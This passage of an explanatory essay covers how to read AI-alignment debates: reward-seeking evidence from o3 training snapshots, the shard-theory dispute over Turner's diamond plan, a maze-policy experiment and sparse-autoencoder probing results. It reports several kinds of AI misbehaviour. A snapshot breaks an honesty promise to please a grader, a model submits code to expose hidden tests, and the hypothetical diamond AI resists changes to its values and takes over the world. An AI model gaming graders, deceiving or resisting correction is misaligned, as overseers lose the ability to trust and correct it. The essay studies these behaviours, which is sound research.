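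Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Believing that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late snapshot and about 2 in the early one.

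On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents about anybody's preferences.

The results cover only coding tasks, and they don't apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released because the snapshots had no safety training. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

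Højmark and colleagues collect other findings that point the same way. Anthropic found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol submitting code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

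### Which predictions can be scored

Chan predicted that training on many kinds of task would favour agents that represent reward and act on it, and the o3 snapshots moved in that direction. We can't tell from one training run whether variety was the cause, because the amount of training was increasing too. But anyone who concluded from Turner's post that a trained model would have no use for thinking about its grader was wrong.

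Turner's own prediction is harder to judge. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. They don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Turner denied only that agents would value reward intrinsically and primarily. A model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would therefore score highly on the new measure without contradicting his prediction. For the same reason, his estimates of 2 to 5 percent and about 60 percent remain unresolved, although the higher one looks reasonable.

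To separate the two motives, researchers could try to convince a model that a grader will score its work but that the score will never affect its training, its use or any other goal it might have. A model that seeks approval only as a means should then stop trying to please the grader. If the model still makes a special effort to get a high score, that would be some evidence of an intrinsic motive, though habit could also explain it.

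Turner's post did mention conditions that could make reward-seeking more likely. He wrote that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, and that he hadn't yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Today's leading models meet both conditions. He deserves some credit for listing them, but less than if he had predicted what would happen. He also wrote that he saw no strong reason to focus on reward optimizers, which has turned out to be poor advice for anyone who trains language models.

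The new evidence may even support shard theory as a whole. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can rely on thoughts about graders in coding tasks and on different habits in ordinary conversation, which is roughly how shards are supposed to work. However, nobody in the exchange predicted a "grader shard" in advance, and shard theory fits this result so easily that it would probably have fit the opposite result too.

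The claim about the path of training (thesis 6) can be partly scored, and the early evidence is mixed. Chan cited small networks that Neel Nanda and others had trained to do addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. The networks solve the problem by combining waves of different frequencies. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights settled on different frequencies. This supports the view that the path matters, but it also makes it harder to believe that people can reliably steer the result (thesis 7). A one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies, while another design used up to 50, which counts against the idea that the design of the network matters little. These results are about how networks do arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

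The claim that agents consist of shards is still too vague to score, but a suggestion from a discussion of Team Shard's experiments would make it more definite. Researchers would put an agent in an unfamiliar level with several objects that used to accompany reward, place them so that going to one requires a detour from another, and see which detours the agent makes. If it goes out of its way for several of them, it must care about each to some extent. The commenter on *Team Shard Status Report* doubted that experiments on agents trained on simple video games could settle much, because those agents may follow fixed rules and do little planning. A convincing test would need an agent that can plan and a prediction, written before the test, of which objects it will pursue and when.

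## Reading an exchange that stalled, with the dispute over the diamond plan

Some exchanges stop before either side has changed its mind or dealt with the other's last point. The fourth step in reading is to find where that happened. A reader lists every objection, follows each one to the last message about it, and gives it one of four marks:

- Answered: the reply meets the objection, and nobody has shown that the reply fails.
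- Conceded: one side accepts the point, though they may deny that it matters much.
- Talked past: the reply deals with a different claim.
- Dropped: somebody made a point or asked a question that the other side never took up.

Then the reader looks for a question that several people asked and that remained unresolved each time, as happened in the dispute over Alex Turner's diamond plan.

### The plan

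Researchers often split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means specifying a goal that is safe to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the AI to pursue it. Someone told Turner, a critic of this split, that he was much more specific in attacking it than in considering alternatives. He responded with *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022), which gives a detailed story about training an AI to value diamonds using only simple techniques.

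He chose diamonds because nobody has to settle what a good future looks like in order to want more of them, yet the task still tests whether people can aim an AI at something. In the story it's even fine for the AI to kill everyone, as long as it goes on to make lots of diamonds. The plan has five stages:

1. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds.
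2. Trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. This strengthens something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", which is the first diamond shard.
3. The tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning chess games and solving mazes. A diamond waits at the end of each, so the diamond shard has a part in every reward. Trainers also reward the AI for preferring a 50 percent chance of five diamonds (2.5 on average) to a certain two.
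4. The AI becomes smart enough to understand its own training. It foresees that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it guards against one, for instance by restoring an earlier copy of itself if its values drift.
5. By now the AI also has shards for power, reward, games and human approval, and they get in each other's way. They settle on a single set of goals in which diamonds dominate. The AI, which has meanwhile taken over the world, makes a great many diamonds.

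Turner warned that he was making up details and that many would turn out wrong. He also thought language models were a likelier route to general AI than the one his plan assumed. But he defended the template and the view that its open questions looked like normal research problems. One of those questions is what happens when an AI that believed it was a robot discovers that it is running on a server farm, since it's not obvious what being "near" a diamond would then mean to it.

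### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a critique of the diamond plan on 13 October 2022. He called the plan admirably concrete and said he was only roughly sketching his beliefs, which he thought was better than saying nothing.

He first argued that training only on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Turner replied that stage 3 of the plan also includes chess games and mazes. He added that reinforcement learning might take the AI beyond human level by rearranging skills it had copied from people, much as simple statistical formulas often beat the experts who chose what to measure, though he admitted that this would take a lot of data. Turner's reply shows that the plan includes training on more than diamonds, but we don't know whether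 the curriculum would produce general intelligence.

Soares had expected the harder tasks, and he next objected that they would reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner agreed that the AI would develop shards unrelated to diamonds. This was a small concession, because his story already included several such shards.

The AI could also learn a slightly wrong version of the diamond goal. It might care about glittering things, or stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" and not "in addition to". He agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the main ways he expected the story to fail, but he called it a research question, not a fatal flaw. Neither of them estimated how large the risk was.

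The exchange about reflection went worse. Soares argued that the values an AI keeps depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts among them. For example, a person might strongly enjoy mocking a rival group and also feel faintly uneasy about it, and we can't tell from the strength of the feelings which one will survive careful thought. Soares wrote that Turner had said almost nothing about this in his section on reflection. Turner replied that the relevant sections were the next two, and restated their argument that an AI that decides by asking what leads to more diamonds won't adopt new values that lead to fewer.

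That argument holds if the AI is still basing its decisions on diamonds when it reflects, which Soares doubted. Turner expected it would be, because a shard strengthened in so many tasks would become active nearly everywhere. One commenter noticed the gap and asked how much rewarding diamonds in mazes would activate the diamond shard while the AI was thinking about itself. Another suspected that shards for science or power-seeking would guide most of the AI's reflection, since they are closer to planning. The diamond shard might then resemble an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around without treating it as a deep value. Neither Turner nor Soares seems to have answered these comments. The main argument about reflection belongs under "talked past", and the commenters' sharper version of it belongs under "dropped".

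Soares also said that Turner was working on the wrong problem. MIRI's diamond-maximizer problem asks for an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, and it allows unrealistic amounts of computing power, because the purpose is to learn how to aim a mind at a target in general. Turner answered that he hadn't claimed to solve that problem. He was right, since a footnote in his post called pure diamond maximizers "anti-natural". But the title mentions "the diamond-alignment problem", and a hurried reader could easily miss the footnote. On 16 December, two months after the critique, Turner added a note to the main text saying that the story was not about getting a maximizer. Turner denies that MIRI's problem is worth working on, but he and Soares never argued that question through.

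Finally, Soares thought that even if the plan worked a little, it wouldn't teach anyone how to aim a mind. Turner compared the plan to the advice to use deep learning for image recognition, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the trained network sees. Soares wanted understanding and Turner was offering a method, so they were again talking past each other. Turner said he was happy to agree to disagree about how much credit the plan deserved.

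Turner's best question came near the end of his reply. Soares had predicted that the AI would probably fill the universe with something that isn't diamond, even if it had a diamond shard. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't simply vote against that plan. An answer would have had to name a mechanism, which people could then have debated. Nothing in the thread reads like a reply from Soares. The discussion continued without him, and a good part of it was about whether people will stop having children as they become smarter and richer, a topic that began as an analogy. An early stall can therefore be easy to miss in a long thread.

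### The labellers' mistakes

John Wentworth thought that most of the individual pieces of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* were basically right, but that the plan had a fatal flaw. Turner had written that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the situations in which the robot should and shouldn't approach. That assumes the trainers never make a mistake. If they do, an AI that learns what the trainers reward will earn more reward than one that learns what a diamond is.

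Turner replied that perfection wasn't crucial to his argument, and he changed the wording, so the phrase Wentworth attacked is no longer in the post. He also argued that stage 2 comes so early, after perhaps 50 to 1,000 labelled approaches, that the AI would have a concept of diamonds but not of the labelling process. Quintin Pope added that it is very hard for networks to infer such hidden causes.

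Wentworth answered that the AI needn't understand the whole process, because a simple pattern in the errors is enough. Turner offered two examples of errors and asked what would go wrong. In one, the trainers reward 99 percent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 percent of approaches to uncut ones. In the other, a grumpy trainer rewards a little too rarely for five minutes. Wentworth pointed out that in both examples the trainers withhold deserved rewards, which does little harm. He argued that the dangerous error is to reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake, because "anything that would fool most people" is a natural enough concept, and a shard for it would beat the diamond shard whenever the two conflicted.

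They then got close to a crux, which is how fast a shard gains influence when it matches the rewards slightly better than other shards do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trainers label 1,000 approaches and mistakenly reward ten fakes. A shard for real diamonds matches 990 of the labels, and a shard for convincing appearances matches all 1,000. If influence grows in proportion to the matches, the second shard ends up about 1 percent stronger. If each extra match doubles its relative influence, it ends up 2^10 = 1,024 times as strong. Wentworth expected something like the doubling, while Turner guessed that growth would be closer to proportional, at least for errors of this kind.

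Wentworth later said that the exact rate wasn't essential, and that Turner seemed to care more about whether many shards share control or a few dominate. Turner agreed that this mattered. He thought that having more shards involved in the bargaining made it more likely that some of them would reflect human values. Wentworth doubted that having more shards would help if they were all flawed in similar ways. Turner replied briefly and said he wouldn't address most of the remaining points just then.

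Another commenter tried to settle the dispute by describing two possible orders of events. If the AI notices the errors first, it exploits them and its values drift. If it first comes to care about protecting its love of diamonds, it avoids exploiting the errors. Wentworth accepted that the second order was possible but expected the AI to notice the errors much sooner. The disagreement about whether the plan had fatal flaws now depended on timing, which researchers could study in smaller networks.

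Some comments and replies are missing from this thread for reasons unrelated to the arguments. After Wentworth speculated that Turner wasn't really looking for problems with his own plan, Turner posted a moderation warning. He later decided that the warning was too harsh and withdrew it, and Wentworth agreed that he should have made the remark in private. But Turner had invited readers to link to any known argument that was fatal to the plan, and another user wrote that they had been about to post examples and, after the warning, probably wouldn't. The lack of such links under the post is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Another critic's long comment went unanswered at first because Turner hadn't seen it. He found it when he happened to visit the critic's profile, then thanked the critic and replied to some of the points.

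### Two meanings of "needs more work"

The January 2023 post "Shard theory alignment requires magic" uses "magic" to mean steps that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do. One is choosing the tasks and rewards. Another is timing when the AI starts to reflect, because an AI that reflects too early will lock in crude goals, and one that reflects too late will already have learned to exploit mistakes in its rewards. The author wrote that anyone who thought the approach didn't need a lot more work had failed to see the magic.

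One of the replies is recognizably Turner's, since it mentions "my response to Nate's critique". He disliked the title, which made it sound as if shard theory depended on miracles, and he thought it quite plausible that the approach didn't need much more work, because good values might form easily. The author asked how anyone would learn that. Turner then separated two claims:

- The approach will fail unless researchers discover more.
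- Nobody can be confident that the approach will work unless researchers discover more.

An uninspected bridge may not need repairs, but it should still be inspected. Turner rejected the first claim and accepted the second.

The author admitted to having been vague, then also defended the first claim, arguing that people who build such an AI have to make many choices and, without a better theory, will get some badly wrong. As a made-up example, if each of ten choices has an 80 percent chance of doing no harm, the chance that all ten are harmless is only about 11 percent (0.8^10). The remaining disagreement was about how much room for error there is. The author also conceded on the title, and the post is now called *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*.

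The method is easy to copy. When both sides keep using the same phrase, a reader can write out each possible meaning as a full sentence and check which ones each side would deny.

### The question that kept coming back

In a comment on the diamond plan, one reader complained of a big gap in the middle of shard theory. The theory starts with simple rules, such as approaching a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that negotiate with each other like rational agents. The commenter asked what happens in between, and whether the theory had just moved the old mystery of how heuristics become a rational agent into the AI's head. Turner thought the gap was somewhat smaller but agreed that it was substantial. Soares's objection about reflection concerns the same gap.

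Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor known for his work on decision theory, asked whether an AI made of shards would eventually turn into something that maximizes a single measure of value. He complained that none of shard theory's main proponents had engaged with this or his other questions, though he allowed that they might not have seen them. Turner then replied that he thought many such AIs would end up as maximizers, but that the shards would choose what to maximize and would reject anything they could foresee going badly by their own standards. Dai asked what would happen if the shards chose badly, or chose something that suited the AI but not people, or if competition forced them to choose before they were ready. He still didn't see why such an AI would be safe. In another discussion, Turner told a critic that he hadn't responded to concerns in detail because he no longer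 put much value on further theoretical work, even on shard theory, and had less hope that debates on LessWrong would achieve much.

In March 2024 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wrote that shard theory's advocates were ignoring the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them. Turner said he wasn't ignoring it and had more he could write, but that he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. He had felt gaslit by people who said that everyone already knew this material, or that they had invented it long ago, but who didn't seem to him to understand it. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. More theory had come to seem less important because he hadn't yet confirmed that real networks develop several shards for different situations. He was sick of posting on the site, and decided to get results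 by experiment instead.

A reviewer of the post that introduced shard theory, on the other hand, thought most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were original. Neuroscientists and people who model the mind as many agents had already described most of them. The new vocabulary made it hard for alignment researchers to find that earlier work and for outsiders to contribute. The reviewer thought LessWrong might encourage this, because reinventing an idea under a new name earns more credit there than pointing to existing research.

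Turner and the reviewer could both be right, because an idea can be old in one field and badly understood in another. But saying "everyone knew this" only disputes the claim to credit and has no bearing on whether the diamond plan would work. A useful follow-up is to ask for an earlier text and check whether it also explains how a collection of small drives becomes a single planner. If it does, shard theorists may have missed the answer they needed most because of the vocabulary.

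### What the maze experiment found

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, with Turner as last author) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

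The researchers tried to predict the mouse's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", which removes more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. A mouse that cared only about reaching its reward quickly should ignore straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. Turner had predicted this effect before the project began and suggested checking for it, reasoning that cheese which looks close should activate a cheese shard more strongly.

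They then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, and 11 of these channels track where the cheese is. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse towards the matching spot in the maze, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing a number, so the network must have other cheese-seeking parts that the researchers hadn't found.

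One commenter asked why a channel was described as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The objection is good, since changing either the motivation or the belief would redirect the mouse. The behaviour still fits several goals that depend on the situation better than it fits a single goal.

The experiment offers some support to both sides of the dispute over the diamond plan. Training with cheese produced an unintended attraction to a corner, the kind of near miss Soares had predicted. But the mouse learned to seek the cheese as well, as Turner had suggested might happen with diamonds. Turner's plan also includes sapphires and chairs to break coincidences like the one between the cheese and the corner, and nobody had done the equivalent for the mouse. The experiment provides no evidence about reflection, because the mouse's network,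 with 3.5 million parameters, doesn't reflect.

### Shard theory by 2026

The maze work led to methods for steering language models, but not back to the diamond plan. The team had recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In May 2023 Turner and others published work that steered a language model, GPT-2-XL, by adding a similar difference to its activity. Such methods became their own field, activation engineering, and people can use them without having a view on shards.

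The theory itself has developed much less. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a follow-up on the same maze network, presents its findings only as starting points for further investigation. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, last edited in January 2026, still describes an active research program. *What should we think about shard theory* calls for re-evaluating the theory now that people can read some of the reasoning that language models write out. But it expresses uncertainty about whether the theory is supposed to hold after the more agentic shards have taken control. The commenter who raised the hole in the middle had asked roughly the same question in 2022.

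## Checking a dispute against experiments, with sparse autoencoders as the case

The fifth step in reading an exchange is to check each experiment against the claim people cite it for. A sound experiment can have little bearing on that claim, as the maze work had little bearing on how an AI would reflect on its values. A reader asks what the researchers measured, which baseline they compared it with, and how far the result generalizes beyond the models and tasks they tried.

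Sparse autoencoders are a good case to practice on because the dispute about them produced many experiments, and several promising results shrank or vanished once somebody tried a better baseline.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a long list of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have activations by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. The directions overlap, but this causes few problems because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

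An SAE tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a list of strengths, z, with one strength for each item in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the classic version, training adjusts the SAE to minimize this quantity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose.

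Suppose a token has only two activations, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three items, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reconstruct the activations perfectly, but their strengths add up to 7 and 5 respectively. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using C alone.

The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. Using C at a strength of 4.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total just under 0.5, so the SAE will understate C. If λ is 10, using no items gives the lowest total. Some newer versions drop this penalty and limit the number of active items directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the K strongest items active.

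Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they collect the texts on which an item is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The answer becomes the item's label, which is a guess from examples and can be wrong.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tests for a concept that researchers chose in advance. They collect some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, run the model on all of them, and fit one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of 1 and −1, the activations (3, 4) get a score of −1. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, turns that score into a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27 percent, that the text contains the concept.

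An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of dictionary items. Researchers usually use only the k items whose average strength differs most between the two groups of texts.

A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

### The hope and the first doubts

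In 2023, researchers reported SAE features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences, in very small language models. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic turned it up to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer. On 31 July, Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of free SAEs for its Gemma 2 models and compared them to a microscope for looking inside a language model.

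The boldest hope for SAEs was that the dictionary would list the concepts a model really uses, so that researchers could check the list for anything dangerous. A more modest hope was that SAEs would be a handy tool. An experiment can refute the first hope without refuting the second, so it matters which one a critic is attacking.

The main early doubt was that nobody could check the dictionary against a model's true concepts, because nobody knows what those are. Researchers mostly compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which is easy to improve but hard to interpret. In 2024 others described "feature absorption", in which an item for, say, words that start with S fails to activate on one such word because a more specific item activates instead. Farrell and colleagues found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. In January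 2025 one group found that SAEs produce interpretable items even from networks with random weights. The same month, Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the counting essay, and Gonçalo Paulo reported that two SAEs trained on the same data learn different items.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with something that other methods can't easily do.

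The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Other people care about this task, and the team expected SAEs to have an advantage in it. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. For example, if all the harmful examples end in a full stop, it may learn to detect full stops. The team thought that a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to learn such patterns, and so would do better on data unlike its training data.

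To create the difference, they took harmful and harmless requests from separate public collections and disguised them. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into complying. They made some dangerous-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The test set of 3,850 examples came from other collections and used other disguises, such as two new jailbreaks and a request to repeat the text in capitals.

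The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new kind of data. A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training set and worked on more data of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new kind. The team had predicted the opposite, which is part of why the post changed people's opinions.

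The post's summary gives a figure of about 20 items, but in the results section five or more already close most of the gap. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, but it is a reason to read beyond the summary.

The team tried to improve the SAEs before judging them. The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no chatbot replies, so they might have lacked items for concepts that matter in conversation. Finetuning them on real chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and so did resetting some of the items before finetuning.

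Another check suggests that part of the problem lies in the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. The team trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of on x. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but on the new kind of data it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the finetuned ones. This probe isn't limited to a few items, so the reconstruction itself must be losing something useful about harmful intent.

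### The one positive result

In an early version of the experiment, one of the items that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They also found and removed other accidental formatting differences, such as endings in brackets.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, as Smith and colleagues point out, because the linear probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Without that cleaning, the probe might have learned to detect question marks. However, the team thought they could probably have found the flaws in the data another way, given more time.

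### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to deprioritize fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and explore other directions, including the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. They wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer for interpretability and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But "DeepMind gave up on SAEs" is a bad summary, because they also wrote that SAEs aren't useless, that other people should still work on them and that the team would keep using them as a tool. They could imagine returning to the research if somebody made real progress on the main flaws.

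The team called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They also put a lot of weight on negative results that other groups had published at about the same time, and on how few good results anyone had. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

A reader who wants to dispute the decision should therefore ask whether the other results are stronger than this one. The experiment covers one concept in one model, and it doesn't show why the SAEs did worse. The team lists several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, so that limiting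 a probe to a few SAE features doesn't make it more likely to use the real ones.

### The same test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had posted a much broader test in February. They collected 113 sets of labelled examples, with tasks that ranged from whether a named athlete plays basketball to whether a headline ran on the front page. Then they looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle and an SAE might help:

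- **Little data.** They trained on as few as two examples.
- **Unbalanced data.** As few as 5 percent of the training examples contained the concept.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed data.** For eight tasks they tested on altered examples, such as translations.

Their comparison imagines a researcher who tries five ordinary methods on validation data that the probes didn't train on, then keeps the best for the final test. They then repeat the process with SAE probes added to the five methods. If the final score rises, SAEs have helped someone who already had the alternatives, which is what a working researcher wants to know.

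With plenty of balanced data, the process chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAEs didn't improve the average score with little data or unbalanced data either. Validation examples would have been misleading for wrong labels and changed data, so the authors compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better in either case, and it often did worse on changed data.

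One of these failures has a clear explanation. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", a single SAE item scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The item hardly responds to the phrase in other languages, and not at all in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples used to write it.

### How good results disappeared

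Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, write that they really wanted SAEs to win. They kept finding promising results, but each time most or all of the advantage disappeared when they put more effort into the baseline.

The clearest case began with an Anthropic study in which SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Most probes use only the last token of a text. Anthropic's used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, which helps if the evidence is spread out. When Kantamneni and Engels did this for SAE probes but kept the ordinary probes on the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7 percent. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from giving only the SAE probes access to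 the whole text. The three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a few datasets could change them a lot.

Another apparent win for SAE probes came from picking the best method after seeing the test scores. On very noisy data, the best SAE probe sometimes scored highest on the test set. But a real user would have to choose a method from validation data, which didn't reliably show when to choose the SAE probe. When many methods are compared on many datasets, some will score highest by luck.

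SAEs did turn up interesting flaws in the data. One item that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with the official labels of a well-known grammar test, and the item was often right. When the authors asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the official label on 25 percent of them. Another item showed that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The authors at first thought only an SAE could reveal such flaws, but Neel Nanda, the senior author, suggested running an ordinary probe over a large amount of other text to see where it responds most strongly. This exposed the same full-stop problem.

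SAEs still made the work considerably easier, because labels and browsing tools already existed. Kantamneni and Engels also doubt that the ordinary method would catch a flaw that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. Speed and breadth could be advantages of SAEs, but AUC measures neither.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Both probing studies test whether SAEs are useful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test whether SAEs find the right concepts. The correct concepts in real activations aren't known, so they generated 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. An SAE with 3,200 items and the correct level of sparsity should recover the original directions.

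In the more realistic version, some directions appear far more often than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and TopK recovered 43 percent, yet all four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The directions they found were almost all common ones. The most common directions appear about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by learning only the common ones. This is a concern for anyone hoping to use SAEs to find a rare and dangerous concept.

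People who quote the 9 percent figure often omit the TopK result. TopK's advantage is even larger in the simpler version, where every direction is equally common. It recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, while one of the other types of SAE found 3 out of 3,200. So SAEs can succeed at this task, at least under ideal conditions. The artificial data also don't reflect how real concepts occur together, such as rain and umbrellas.

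The second half of the paper uses real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs normally and compared them with handicapped versions in which some parts start out random and stay that way. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned a model's concepts, the handicapped versions should do much worse. These are the results for one SAE type on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 items for 2,304 activations:

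| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept with one item | Editing a fact cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions must stay close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions stay random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights stay random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.50 in the third column. The last column measures, for example, whether changing some items can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it outputs for Paris.

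According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 to the SAEs' 0.72 at detecting concepts and 0.73 to their 0.72 at editing. In the table, the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. The baseline that scored 0.73 at editing is clearly behind the trained SAEs at detection, and the one that scored 0.69 at detection is far behind them at editing. In the paper's own statistical tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. It would be fairer to say that the baselines come surprisingly close to the trained SAEs.

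The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Training can therefore determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Even so, the results cast doubt on the tests, because an SAE with random directions should not score within 0.03 of a trained one at detecting concepts. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of items, some will line up with any given concept by chance. The usual interpretability score, which measures how well a label predicts when an item is active, was barely higher for the trained SAEs (0.90) than for those that stayed close to random (0.88).

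That score has another weakness, which Smith and colleagues had illustrated with an extreme case. If most items in an SAE each detected one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable items carried all the important information, the average score would still be excellent. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to items that are active more often.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and state that they are not rejecting SAEs themselves. A new SAE that beat the random versions by a wide margin would be better evidence of real learning than another improvement in reconstruction.

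### Did the tasks favour linear probes?

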